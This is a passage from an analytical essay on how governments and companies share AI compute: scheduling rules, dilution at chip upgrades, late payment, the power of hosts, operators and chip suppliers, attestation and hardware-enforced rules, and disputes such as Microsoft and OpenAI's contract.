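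An annual budget of machine-days is the usual alternative to fair-share. It gives a minister a number to defend in parliament, and it protects a member that needs its time late in the year. But members tend to leave their time unused until autumn and then all want the machine at once. Many computing centres combine the two, so that the budget limits each project's total use and fair-share sets the order in which jobs run.

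### When one member wants most of the machine

Fair-share scheduling works best with thousands of small jobs. A large training run is a single job that needs most of the chips for weeks, and the chips have to work in step, so a member can't split the run across whichever chips happen to be idle.

If four members each own 25% of the machine, each is entitled to about 91 machine-days a year. One of them wants to train a model on 80% of the machine for 60 days. That would use 48 machine-days, well within its annual share, but it would leave the other three with a fifth of the machine. Together they would get 12 machine-days in that period instead of the 45 they are entitled to.

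The scheduler's default rules would prevent this. Computing centres usually limit how long a job may run, so a long training run has to save its progress and rejoin the queue. On LUMI, a job can ordinarily run for up to two days on up to 1,024 of the 2,978 GPU nodes, about a third. Suppose all four members have used exactly their shares, so each scores 0.5, and one member's run then takes 80% of the machine for a day. With a one-week half-life, that member's score drops to 0.43 by the next morning and the others' scores rise to 0.52. If the run has to rejoin the queue then, it loses many of its chips on the second day.

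The operator can get around this with a reservation, which takes chips out of the queue and gives them to one user. The formula then no longer applies, so the board or the operator has to choose who gets a reservation and when. Clearing chips for a reservation also wastes machine time. If other jobs may run for two days, up to 1.6 machine-days can go unused while those jobs finish, unless short jobs fill the gaps. The agreement should specify whose budget is charged for the unused time.

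In theory, the other members can recover all their lost machine time within the year. They need 86% of the machine for the remaining 305 days, and the member that did the training has just enough budget left to use the rest. A research group can often accept the delay, but a ministry that uses a model on the same machine to answer citizens' questions cannot, because extra machine time in October doesn't make up for questions that went unanswered in August.

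Reserving a slice of the machine is probably the cheapest way to protect services that must run all the time. Members can take turns using the rest. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how fishers at Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, shared fishing spots after boats fought over the best ones. They listed the spots and drew lots for them each September. From then on, every boat moved one spot along each day, so each got a turn at the best places.

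With four members, each could have one 60-day window a year with 80% of the machine. A member would use 48 machine-days in its own window, 12 during the other three windows, and 31 in the remaining 125 days, for a total of 91, its full quarter share. But training schedules slip. A member whose data isn't ready in March will want to swap windows, and one that is ready has reason to charge for the swap. If machine-days in a window counted for more against a member's share (1.2 each, for example), members would ask for a window only when they need it, and the extra time would go to the members who wait.

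Governments that only buy time in a gigafactory are in a weaker position. They can ask for a single large allocation, but the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide it. In the example priced at €2 per chip-hour, a run on 32,000 chips for 60 days would take 46 million chip-hours, nearly two years of the platform time that the Union and the state bought together.

### New chips and old shares

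Members buy the first machine together, but its chips need replacing after four or five years. If some members no longer have the money or the interest by then, the shares have to change.

Suppose the four members with 25% each spent €4 billion on chips, and two and a half years later three of them put €3 billion into new ones. The fourth member's share becomes a quarter of the old chips' value divided by the combined value of the old and new chips. If the members value the old chips at €1 billion, the fourth member owns €250 million of €4 billion, or 6.25%. If they value them at €2 billion, it owns €500 million of €5 billion, or 10%. The difference is about 14 machine-days a year, and it depends only on how the members value the old chips.

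Both figures are defensible. Writing the chips off evenly over five years leaves €2 billion in the accounts at that point, while a dealer in used hardware might pay €1 billion. The fourth member has a good argument for the higher figure. If new chips do twice as much work per euro, matching the old ones' computing power would cost €2 billion. At that value, the member's 10% of the larger machine gives it exactly as much computing power as its 25% of the old one. At €1 billion, it loses more than a third of its computing power, even though the old chips still work.

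The other three can reply that the old chips take up space and electricity that newer ones would use better. If the grid connection is full, the old chips must be removed, and they are then worth only what a dealer will pay. This argument is strong at a site with limited power but weaker where the hall has room to spare. The fourth member has also paid for a quarter of the hall and the grid connection. Keeping separate accounts for the building and the chips avoids some of this dispute, because a member that skips an upgrade then loses only part of its share of the chips.

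Members are most likely to agree on a valuation method before any of them knows who will be short of money at the next upgrade. Once they know, the members paying for the upgrade want a low valuation, while the member who isn't paying wants a high one. Where votes depend on contributions, whoever loses this dispute also loses influence over the next decision.

Buying compute time avoids dilution, but the buyers may overpay when the machine expands. EuroHPC JU's specifications require that when a gigafactory expands, the new price per unit of performance be no higher than in the original bid. If chips continue to give about 30% more performance per euro each year, the hardware cost per unit will have fallen by more than half after three years. If the price stayed the same, the consortium would keep that saving. The contracting authorities can ask for a lower price, but by then the consortium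 is the only seller.

### Late payment and payment in kind

Suppose instead that the fourth member agrees to the €3 billion upgrade but pays its €750 million share six months late. The other members can borrow the missing money, which costs about €19 million at 5% interest. If they refuse and the supplier won't deliver the chips until it is paid in full, the delay costs about €300 million in lost hardware value, as much as a six-month deadlock. The other members will therefore cover the gap, and the late payer knows they will. The simplest deterrent is to charge late payers interest well above the market rate. The agreement can also let the other members collect that interest in machine-days if the late payer doesn't pay it.

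Members of a consortium often pay late because their parliaments have not approved the money. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is being built jointly by the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement came into force, the US Congress approved about $11 million of the $160 million that the administration had requested for the project that year. Nobody had planned for a default so early. The project survived partly because construction had barely begun. A compute consortium with chips on order would have less room to absorb a missed payment.

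ITER is also the largest experiment with in-kind contributions, which means equipment, staff or services in place of money. The EU covers about 45% of construction and the six other members about 9% each, and around nine tenths of these contributions come as components that members build at home. The members split the production of some of the most difficult parts because they all wanted their industries to learn how to make them. Europe made ten of the giant magnet coils that surround the reactor and Japan made nine. Europe and South Korea divided the nine sections of the vacuum vessel.

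The ITER agreement fixes a credit for each component, and the member that builds it bears the actual cost. A country that overspends on its magnets therefore can't bill the others, but nobody has a reliable total, because members need not disclose what they paid. In 2006 the members expected construction to cost about €5 billion. A decade later the estimate was around €20 billion, and the new schedule that ITER's management presented in 2024 adds roughly €5 billion. The reactor was originally due to start up in 2016, and the new schedule has it starting research in 2034.

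In-kind supply contributed to ITER's delays because a late or faulty component holds up every member, while its maker pays only for the repair. In 2022 ITER found that the edges of vacuum vessel sections from South Korea were too uneven to weld together as planned. Repairing them took years, during which the other members kept paying staff on the site. ITER was also delayed because its design was incomplete when the members signed and because the reactor is the first of its kind.

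Chips are easier to fit together than reactor parts, but a fixed credit works badly for them. Suppose a member with a national chip maker promises €500 million of chips at today's prices and delivers them two years later. If performance per euro rises 30% a year, the same computing power would then cost about €300 million, but the member would still have a €500 million share. Members can prevent this by basing the credit on the chips' performance on the day they start work. The same applies to a host that contributes land or cheap electricity, whose value is even easier to exaggerate.

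The Council of the European Union closed one loophole of this sort. A member state may lend EuroHPC some of its own time on a supercomputer or gigafactory, mainly for start-ups and small companies, but the loan doesn't count as an in-kind contribution. Otherwise a state could get credit once for buying the time and again for lending it.

### Free riding and pledges

The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE), which began in 2010, was the main provider of shared supercomputers to European researchers before EuroHPC. France, Germany, Italy and Spain each promised computing time worth €100 million over the first five years, on machines that they owned and ran. Researchers from any member country could apply, and PRACE awarded the time on scientific merit.

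Time went to the best scientists, as intended, but a country with good scientists and no large machine got the most for its money. The roughly twenty members other than the four hosts paid little more than membership fees, a form of free riding that the rules allowed. The hosts tolerated this for the first period, but when their commitments expired, the members took until 2017 to agree on a second programme. Meanwhile, the hosts had little reason to offer more time than they could justify at home.

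LUMI corrects this by awarding only the EU body's half of the time on merit. Each of the eleven countries allocates the part of the other half that it paid for through its own national procedure. A country can still get more time than it contributed through the merit half, but this doesn't directly reduce the other countries' shares. The partners also make small in-kind contributions by employing specialists who together form the machine's user support team. In-kind contributions work well here because another country can replace a missing specialist within months without delaying the machine.

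When time is split by country, any share that a country's own researchers don't use may be wasted or go to the other countries without payment, and a strong Polish project can't use Belgian time without Belgium's consent. PRACE's method was probably better for scientists as a whole, but LUMI's is easier to fund, and ministries that need to justify the next machine will tend to prefer it.

CERN shares the cost differently, through pledges from national funding agencies. The Large Hadron Collider produces far more data than the laboratory can process, so about 170 computing centres in some forty countries store and analyse it together in the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid. The agencies pledge processing power, disk and tape for each year. Independent experts first check whether the experiments need what they ask for, and a board of the funding agencies meets twice a year to compare needs with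 pledges. The grid publishes how much each centre delivered and how often it was available.

The pledges aren't legally binding and the grid imposes no fines. Some pledges fall short of what the experiments request, but other centres often supply more than they promised, and the system has handled the collider's data since 2010. It works largely because a country that delivers too little first harms its own physicists, who work on the same experiments and have to explain the shortfall to colleagues. The work also consists of millions of independent jobs, so if one centre fails, others can take over its part.

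In a consortium that trains large models, a member that pays late may harm only the others' projects, and a run on 80% of the machine cannot move to a centre in another country on short notice. Non-binding pledges are therefore a poor model for funding the machine. The grid's independent check of users' requests would suit a consortium much better, because members that want a 60-day window have a strong incentive to overstate their needs.

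### Ostrom's principles applied

Ostrom, whose work on shared resources won her a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied irrigation systems, pastures, forests and fisheries that local people had run for 100 to 1,000 years. She found eight principles common to those that lasted. Clear boundaries determine who may use the resource. The rules fit local conditions and tie what people take to what they put in. People affected by the rules can help change them. Users, or people who answer to them, monitor how the resource is used. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. Disputes are cheap to settle. Governments leave users free to organise themselves. Large systems have several layers, each handling its own business.

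A supercomputer meets some of these at almost no extra cost, because only people with an account can use it and the scheduler records every job. This is an advantage over a fishery, where both boundaries and monitoring are expensive. All three of the shared computing projects had this advantage, so it does little to explain why PRACE struggled to renew its funding and the CERN grid did not.

The link between what members contribute and what they receive explains more. PRACE had almost no such link, and its hosts became reluctant to pay. LUMI has a strict one for half of the machine, and six countries, Norway among them, are now paying for a successor. ITER gives every member all the scientific results, however little it paid, and none has left. But members can share results without using them up, while machine time is limited, so a compute consortium that shared its time without regard to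 contributions should expect PRACE's problem.

The case for graduated penalties is harder to make, because the CERN grid has lasted without any. Embarrassment serves the same purpose there, since the same physicists meet several times a year. Members of a compute consortium that are also rivals in AI would feel less embarrassment, so they need written penalties. The small early penalties matter as much as the large later ones. If the only penalty for a late payment is suspension, the other members will hesitate to use it over a two-month delay, and the late member learns that it can pay late without consequence.

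The grid and LUMI also allocate time in layers, so a dispute between two Danish research groups over LUMI time goes to the Danish body that allocates it and doesn't involve the other ten countries. The gigafactory rules are less clear about where such a dispute would go, because the Union, the states and the private partners all use the same machine through contracts with a single consortium.

Ostrom's communities differ from a compute consortium in two ways that limit how much her principles can help. First, most of the farmers expected their children to use the same canals, so they had a lot to lose by cheating a neighbour. A gigafactory contract lasts six and a half years, and a member that plans to leave at the end has little to lose by cheating in the final year. Second, the irrigation systems that lasted tied each farmer's duty to clear the canals to the farmer's share of the water.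 That is a sound rule for paying electricity bills and staff. But canals need about the same work every year, while replacing chips takes several billion euros at once every four or five years, and a member that has always paid its share of the running costs may be unable to pay its share of the replacement.

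## The power of the host, the operator and the chip supplier

A member's votes and share of machine time give it rights against the other members, but no power over the grid company at the site, the administrators who can close its account, or the government that licenses the next shipment of chips. Even if the board votes unanimously for a training run, the run can stop because a court has frozen the machine or a replacement part is waiting for an export licence.

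### The host state

A host can put pressure on its partners without breaking the consortium agreement, because it keeps its ordinary legal powers over everything on its territory. Its courts can freeze assets over an unpaid debt, its grid company can cut the power, and its customs office can stop the chips from leaving.

What courts can seize depends on who owns the machine. EuroHPC owns LUMI, and a protocol to the EU treaties protects EuroHPC's property from seizure unless the Court of Justice authorises it. A Finnish court can't hand LUMI's processors to a creditor without that authorisation. A gigafactory under the current call will belong to private companies, which have no such protection. According to EuroHPC JU's June briefing, Union law governs the contract, and the host country's law fills the gaps. If the consortium went bankrupt, the case would go to a national court, and the governments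 still waiting for machine time would be among many creditors.

A government can seize control of a company quickly, even in a country with a reputation for protecting investors. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law from 1952 to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a chip maker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. About a week later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under an administrator, so Wingtech still owned them but could no longer vote. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short. The minister suspended the order in November. Nexperia could not supply its customers without the Chinese plant, which he did not control.

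A host can also cut electricity for legitimate reasons, which makes abuse hard to prove. CERN draws most of its power from the French grid. In 2022, when France feared winter shortages, CERN ended the collider's run two weeks early and planned to cut the next year's running by a fifth. In Texas, a 2025 law lets the grid operator disconnect large new sites in an emergency. If a gigafactory's hardware loses about €50 million in value a month, a two-week stop costs around €23 million. The partners can't tell whether a friendlier government would have found the power elsewhere. The hosting agreement can at least require the host to treat the site like other large industrial users and to repay lost computing time from its own share.

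A member that wants to move its chips to another country would probably need a US licence as well as the host's permission, since US export rules still apply when the chips move from one foreign country to another. EuroHPC JU also requires that the processors be used only for the gigafactory, and that nobody transfer them without EuroHPC JU's explicit agreement. This protects governments against a consortium that collects public money and then sells its chips, but it also keeps the chips within the host's reach.

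### The operator

On an ordinary supercomputer, a handful of administrators have full control of the system software. They can read any file, look into the memory of a running job, edit the usage records, close an account and change how the scheduler prioritizes jobs. A member would notice a closed account but might never notice that someone had copied its model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training produces) takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

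Maintenance is easier to see but hard to contest, because each stop may have a good technical reason. If the operator stops the machine three times for two days each during a member's 60-day window for a large run, the member loses a tenth of its window. Publishing the maintenance calendar a year ahead and crediting members for unplanned stops would remove much of the operator's discretion.

The members also need records that the operator can't secretly change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips, and judged that billing data such as chip-hours, network traffic and power draw are usable now. But the provider collects those data itself. A consortium could send every new log entry to all members at once and give them separate readings from the power meter. If the log shows half the machine idle in a week when the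 meter shows full load, somebody ran jobs that the log doesn't contain, though the meter can't show what they were.

Even an honest operator must obey its own country's laws. A US law from 2018 requires American cloud companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft France's legal director to guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened.

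EuroHPC JU responds by requiring a European coordinator to be "in full control" of a gigafactory's core operations and all data to stay inside the EU. This reduces the risk from American law, but it concentrates the operator's power in one company, and the funding governments get no administrator access of their own. The rule also has a gap for global anchor customers that run their own part of the capacity. Open Future quotes the tender as saying that their services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". One building could therefore hold a European-run section and an American-run section, and the answer to the French senators' question could differ between them.

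### The chip supplier and its government

A consortium needs its chip supplier long after the sale. The supplier writes the drivers and firmware, replaces chips that fail and decides who gets the next generation. According to several press reports, Nvidia used this position in 2026 to influence whom its customers serve.

In July Nvidia launched a programme in which it promised to rent capacity in new data centres and guarantee them a minimum revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia had told some cloud companies in the programme to lease the chips only to customers it approved. The Next Web (2026) adds that Nvidia wanted the capacity spread over several smaller AI firms, and that some Nvidia employees feared antitrust trouble. Nvidia denied pausing some of the deals, but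 its quoted statement does not mention the leasing condition.

The limits on Chinese customers tightened within a month. At the start of November, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's data-centre partners had to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). By 26 November, sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to sell to cloud firms that would rent any capacity to Chinese companies, according to two unnamed people cited by CNBC (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

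*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays another report, from *The Information*, that Nvidia wants the names and needs of a cloud firm's customers before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if the data centre runs late. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, losing chips over delays is a greater danger to a consortium than having to disclose customers, because a project that waits for several parliaments to release money is more likely to run late than a private company's.

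The sellers were reacting to a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, announced in mid-November to stop companies from reaching restricted chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other arms-embargoed countries. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 3% of the smallest gigafactory.

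This makes each co-owner dependent on the others' customers. Suppose four members each own a quarter of a site with 25,000 H100s, and one of them rents an eighth of its time to a company with a Chinese parent. That customer has the equivalent of 781 chips, which is over the limit. The licence requirement covers chips bound for the whole data centre, so the other three members could find their own upgrade held up. Relying only on chips already delivered doesn't avoid the problem, because the rule also covers later transfers and changes of use. A consortium agreement therefore needs to limit whom members may sell time to, though many members will see that as interference with their share. Gigafactories are less exposed than most sites, since EuroHPC JU admits only users from "like-minded countries".

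Export orders can also reach AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic could not verify customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and worldwide access returned the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

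Anthropic could switch off its models in an evening because it runs them as a service. Chips already installed in Finland or Japan keep working without their maker's permission, so a similar order against Nvidia would do damage more slowly, as parts failed, updates stopped and the chips neared replacement. A consortium that buys its own chips but plans to offer an American company's models on them could still lose those models quickly.

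In its June briefing on the EU's planned gigafactories, EuroHPC JU demanded that the infrastructure be "immune from extraterritorial interferences". It also told contractors who buy American processors to guarantee compliance with any US restriction on their use, in line with the EU-US trade statement of August 2025. The two demands are compatible only if immunity covers data and daily operations but not the chips. A US restriction would then become a duty under a European contract, and the EU's General Court might have to enforce it. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider European chips, mainly for the second phase, but does not require them.

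Japan has the same exposure. Noetra, a joint venture in robotics AI with 44 investors, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings says is still subject to US jurisdiction. Brookings suggests shared stockpiles of chips, support for chip makers such as Rapidus in Japan and Samsung in South Korea, and freely downloadable models as a fallback, but concedes that none of this would close the gap in frontier compute. If performance per euro improves by 30% a year, a €100 million stockpile loses about €23 million in value in the first year, so stockpiling makes sense for little beyond spare parts. Mutual dependence may be stronger protection, since American chip production relies on European lithography machines and Korean memory, but Brookings advises against using those supplies as a threat.

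### What attestation lets a member check

Hardware can take away some of the operator's power to read other members' data. Confidential computing is a feature of recent processors that keeps a job's data encrypted or walled off while the job runs, so that administrators can't read it. It works together with attestation, a signed report from a chip that lets a remote party check what software it is running. If a Danish ministry wanted to run a confidential model on a machine in Finland, the process would go roughly as follows:

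1. At the factory, the maker places a secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a protected session starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and settings. The server's main processor does the same for the software that will handle the data.
3. The ministry sends a random number, and the processors sign reports that contain the number and the fingerprints. The random number prevents the operator from presenting an old report.
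4. The ministry checks the signatures against the maker's certificates, confirms that the maker has not revoked them, and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.
5. If everything matches, the ministry sends the key that decrypts its data and model, in a form that only this session can open.

The ministry now knows that the chip is genuine and is running the expected software. The report does not show whether the ministry is getting its fair share of time or whether the software has a flaw, and it doesn't normally show which country the chip is in. The operator can still delay the job, and the host can still cut the power.

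The ministry also has to trust several parties with no seat on the board. The chip maker could in principle certify a false chip or sign altered firmware, and it publishes the lists of valid certificates and expected fingerprints. Most chip makers are American, so a ministry that adopts confidential computing usually replaces much of its trust in Finnish administrators with trust in an American company and the US government.

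University researchers showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections on widely used processors, and manufacturers replied that their designs do not cover such attacks. The host and the operator have the easiest physical access, so attestation protects members better against an administrator snooping through software than against a host government that seizes the machine. Members can reduce this risk with cameras, seals on the racks and their own on-site inspectors.

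Large training runs are also harder to protect, because the protection has to cover every link between the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that the GPU version did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs. Nvidia's Rubin generation extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, which is enough to run a large model, but a large training run uses tens of thousands of chips.

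### Chips that enforce the members' rules

Petrie and colleagues go further and propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor that checks everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could report on the chip's work, as attestation does, and also block work that breaks a rule. The owner alone could set the rules, or changes could require a quorum of states. Opening the enclosure would wipe the secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

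Four governments that share a machine might agree that any run on more than half of the chips needs signatures from three of them. A member would describe its run, three governments would sign a licence with an expiry date, and the guarantee processors would check the signatures before the run could start. A host that seized the building could switch the machine off but couldn't use it for a large run of its own, so it would gain much less from the seizure. The members could also try to link their shares, so that the host's jobs stop whenever its partners' jobs do. This would address the commitment problem, because the host's promise would no longer depend on its future goodwill.

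The same design could turn a deadlock on the board into a shutdown. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip without one. If each update needed three of the four signatures, any two governments could stop the machine within about three months by refusing to sign. Members would need a default that keeps the old rules in force, and a list of permitted work that no later vote can remove, which Petrie and colleagues include among their options.

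None of these mechanisms is available to buy. On Ansari's four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", the mechanisms that international agreements need most, such as counting a chip's computations inside the chip, are among the least mature. Space on the chip is not the obstacle, since one design's 10,000 small security blocks, each with under 40,000 transistors, would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The sealed design with a single guarantee processor is easier to harden but has a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would reduce speed. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide use.

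Those estimates put wide use between late 2031 and 2034, counting from the publication of Ansari's study in April 2026. The gigafactories' first chips should be running by the second half of 2028, so members could hope for guarantee processors only in the replacements. A consortium needs only enough chips for its own hall, which could bring the date forward by several years, but it would have to persuade a maker to build them. The seven gigafactories together need at least 220,000 H100 equivalents in their first phase, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has almost seven times as many. A maker with customers of that size has little reason to redesign its chips for the EU.

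These chips would also shift the struggle for control from the host's building to the factory. Petrie and colleagues accept that the supply chain would have to satisfy every party, and they want an open design that anyone can audit. That helps only if the factory follows the design. To check, members could buy extra chips at random and take some apart, which is expensive but feasible for governments. The factory is easier to trust than a host in one respect, because a state can test a sample of chips before it pays but has to rely on the host for as long as the machine runs.

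Even if every chip works as its maker claims, the maker's government could still cut off the consortium. It could not change a rule that needs three signatures, but it could forbid the maker to supply updates. Chips that need an update every three months would then stop working in Finland, just as Anthropic's models did. A consortium outside the United States should probably refuse chips that expire, or keep the means of producing updates in several countries. Ansari points out that hardware rules are practical now because so few companies make advanced chips, and that the time to introduce them is running out. Having so few makers also gives those companies and their governments a lot of power over everyone else.

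A consortium may not need perfect security. Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware, modelled on the seals and cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to monitor nuclear material. Partners who have a contract and a court to enforce it mainly need to know when someone has broken a seal, so that they can stop sending data and claim compensation. Tamper evidence would not help against a host that no longer cares about the contract.

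### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Against the host | Against the operator | Against the supplier and its government | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites | Good while the sites are of similar value | Good if each site has its own operator | None | Smaller sites, expensive links between them |
| Neutral host | Fair | None | Depends on US rules for that country | Higher prices, fewer suitable sites |
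| Split keys | Protects data, not electricity | Good | None | Slower repairs |
| Operator answerable to all | Little | Good | None | Slower decisions, mixed staff |

When a consortium has several sites, each host has something to lose. If Finland uses its position as host to pressure its partners in Kajaani, a partner can do the same to Finland's share of a site in Poland. This protection weakens if one site gets new chips in 2030 and the other still has those of 2027, because the threat against the older site then matters much less. EuroHPC JU lets gigafactories spread over several countries but requires fast fibre links between the sites. Morrison Foerster explains that under the new US rule, data centres that share resources over such links count as one when regulators measure access by Chinese-owned companies. A consortium with Chinese-owned customers would have to choose between running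 its sites as one machine and staying under the limit.

A **neutral host** has less reason to take sides, but it still has laws and allies. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia within days of the 2022 invasion. Neutrality also doesn't guarantee access to chips. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have sorted countries into tiers and limited chips for the middle one. Of the eleven countries that share LUMI, six were in the top tier and five (Switzerland, Poland, Czechia, Estonia and Iceland) were in the middle one. The US never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it, but the November replacement adds licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and exempts buyers headquartered in the US. Singapore would otherwise be an obvious neutral host for an Asian consortium.

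**Split keys** divide administrator access among members so that, for example, any three of five must approve its use. The internet's address system has worked this way since 2010. Three of its seven trusted keyholders must attend a ceremony before anyone can use the master key that secures it. In February 2020 the organisers postponed a ceremony for three days because a safe wouldn't open. That delay is tolerable for a key used four times a year, but a supercomputer can fail at any hour and need a faster repair. A consortium would therefore need an emergency procedure in which one administrator can act alone and every member immediately gets a record of it. Both of the address system's key safes are in the United States, so its international keyholders still depend on one host.

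An **operator answerable to all members** removes the conflict of interest that arises when one member's staff run everyone's machine. Intelsat's members insisted on this, and by the end of the 1970s a staff that reported to all of them had replaced Comsat as manager of the satellites. A compute consortium could do the same with a joint company, staff on loan from each member and a contract that the board can end. The staff would still have to obey the host's courts. A multinational team's administrators might also lose access to American technology they depended on under an order like the one of June 2026, which excluded people by nationality.

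## Disputes between companies that share data centres

Companies have shared far larger AI data centres than governments have, and outsiders can see more of their disputes, because companies sue each other and stock-market rules force them to publish some contract terms. Few of these sites are jointly owned, though, and usually one company owns the building or the chips and another rents them. The outcome of most disputes depended on which party could leave without losing much at the time.

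### Partners that split before they built

At the end of May 2025, the German companies SAP, Siemens, Deutsche Telekom, Ionos (an internet provider) and the Schwarz Group (which owns the Lidl supermarkets) announced that they would build an AI gigafactory together. The EU was then offering up to 35% of the cost, and applicants had until 20 June to express interest. By that day the group had split up. heise online's *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now* relays a report in the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that Telekom and Schwarz had both claimed the leadership. The site was also in dispute. Schwarz pointed to its data centre in Lübbenau, in eastern Germany, while the premiers of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia each proposed their own state.

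The disputes over leadership and site were probably connected. The company that supplies the site becomes the host, so the other four would have been paying for a machine on a competitor's land. German companies expected a gigafactory to cost at least €6 billion. At €6 billion, five equal partners would each have paid about €780 million after the subsidy. None of them had spent much of that by June, so they could leave with little loss beyond embarrassment.

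Most of the companies also had other options. According to heise online's *Selection process for AI gigafactories*, Schwarz applied through its own IT subsidiary, and Ionos applied with the construction company Hochtief for a site with more than 50,000 chips. Telekom submitted its own expression of interest (cloudmagazin, 2025) and separately agreed with Nvidia on a smaller data centre with at least 10,000 chips. SAP stayed out and said it would concentrate on software, although one of its board members thought that such a project "can only be done in partnership".

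The group had no contract, and its five members had not agreed on how to choose the lead partner and the site before each of them had a favourite. The same question would arise again under the EU's current rules, since every gigafactory consortium must name a single coordinator. A group could settle it with sealed offers, for example, in which each candidate host commits to an electricity price and a date for the grid connection.

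Stargate also began as a plan for joint ownership. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, announced a new company that would spend up to $500 billion on American data centres within four years. SoftBank was to be responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. Six months later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed on important terms, including where to build, and that the new company had not completed any data-centre deals.

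OpenAI went ahead by signing separate contracts for separate sites. At Abilene, Oracle supplies the computing but leases the buildings from a venture of the developer Crusoe and two investment firms, although Epoch AI lists Oracle as the site's owner. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, filling that campus would cost about $440 billion, close to the cost of the entire original plan. The partners are now suppliers and customer, but they still own parts of each other. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and in January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy.

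With separate leases, a disagreement with SoftBank over one site doesn't stop Oracle from building another. But each supplier now carries its own risk. Oracle had to sell shares and bonds to build for OpenAI, and Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that the company publicly denied in advance any story that the contract was not fully funded. According to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), the funding includes credit from Oracle's own suppliers. Leaving would now be hard for both sides, because few other customers could fill so much space at once and OpenAI would need years to find the same capacity elsewhere.

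### Microsoft and OpenAI's exclusive supply contract

Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2019, when it made the first of several investments that came to more than $13 billion. It had a supply contract and a claim on future profits but no vote on the board, as the board crisis of 2023 showed. Exclusivity still gave Microsoft some control, because OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build data centres.

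OpenAI soon wanted more computing capacity. On the day the partners announced Stargate, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing for a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI could now seek capacity from any company, but Microsoft had the first chance to provide it.

The harder negotiation came later in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. If the change didn't happen by the end of the year, a funding round led by SoftBank could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion, so delay hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. The companies settled in October. Microsoft consented and gave up its right of first refusal. In return it received about 27% of the new company and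 a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its cloud services.

Under the older contract, Microsoft's rights to new technology would have ended once OpenAI's board declared that the company had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. One party could thus have cancelled the other's rights on its own. The October settlement gave the decision to an independent panel.

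That settlement lasted six months. OpenAI made a large agreement with Amazon in February 2026, and in March the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action. In April, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract again to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. They had changed the main terms three times in about fifteen months without going to court. A consortium that required members to buy all their compute from the shared machine would probably face similar pressure once one member needed more than it could supply.

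### Landlords and tenants

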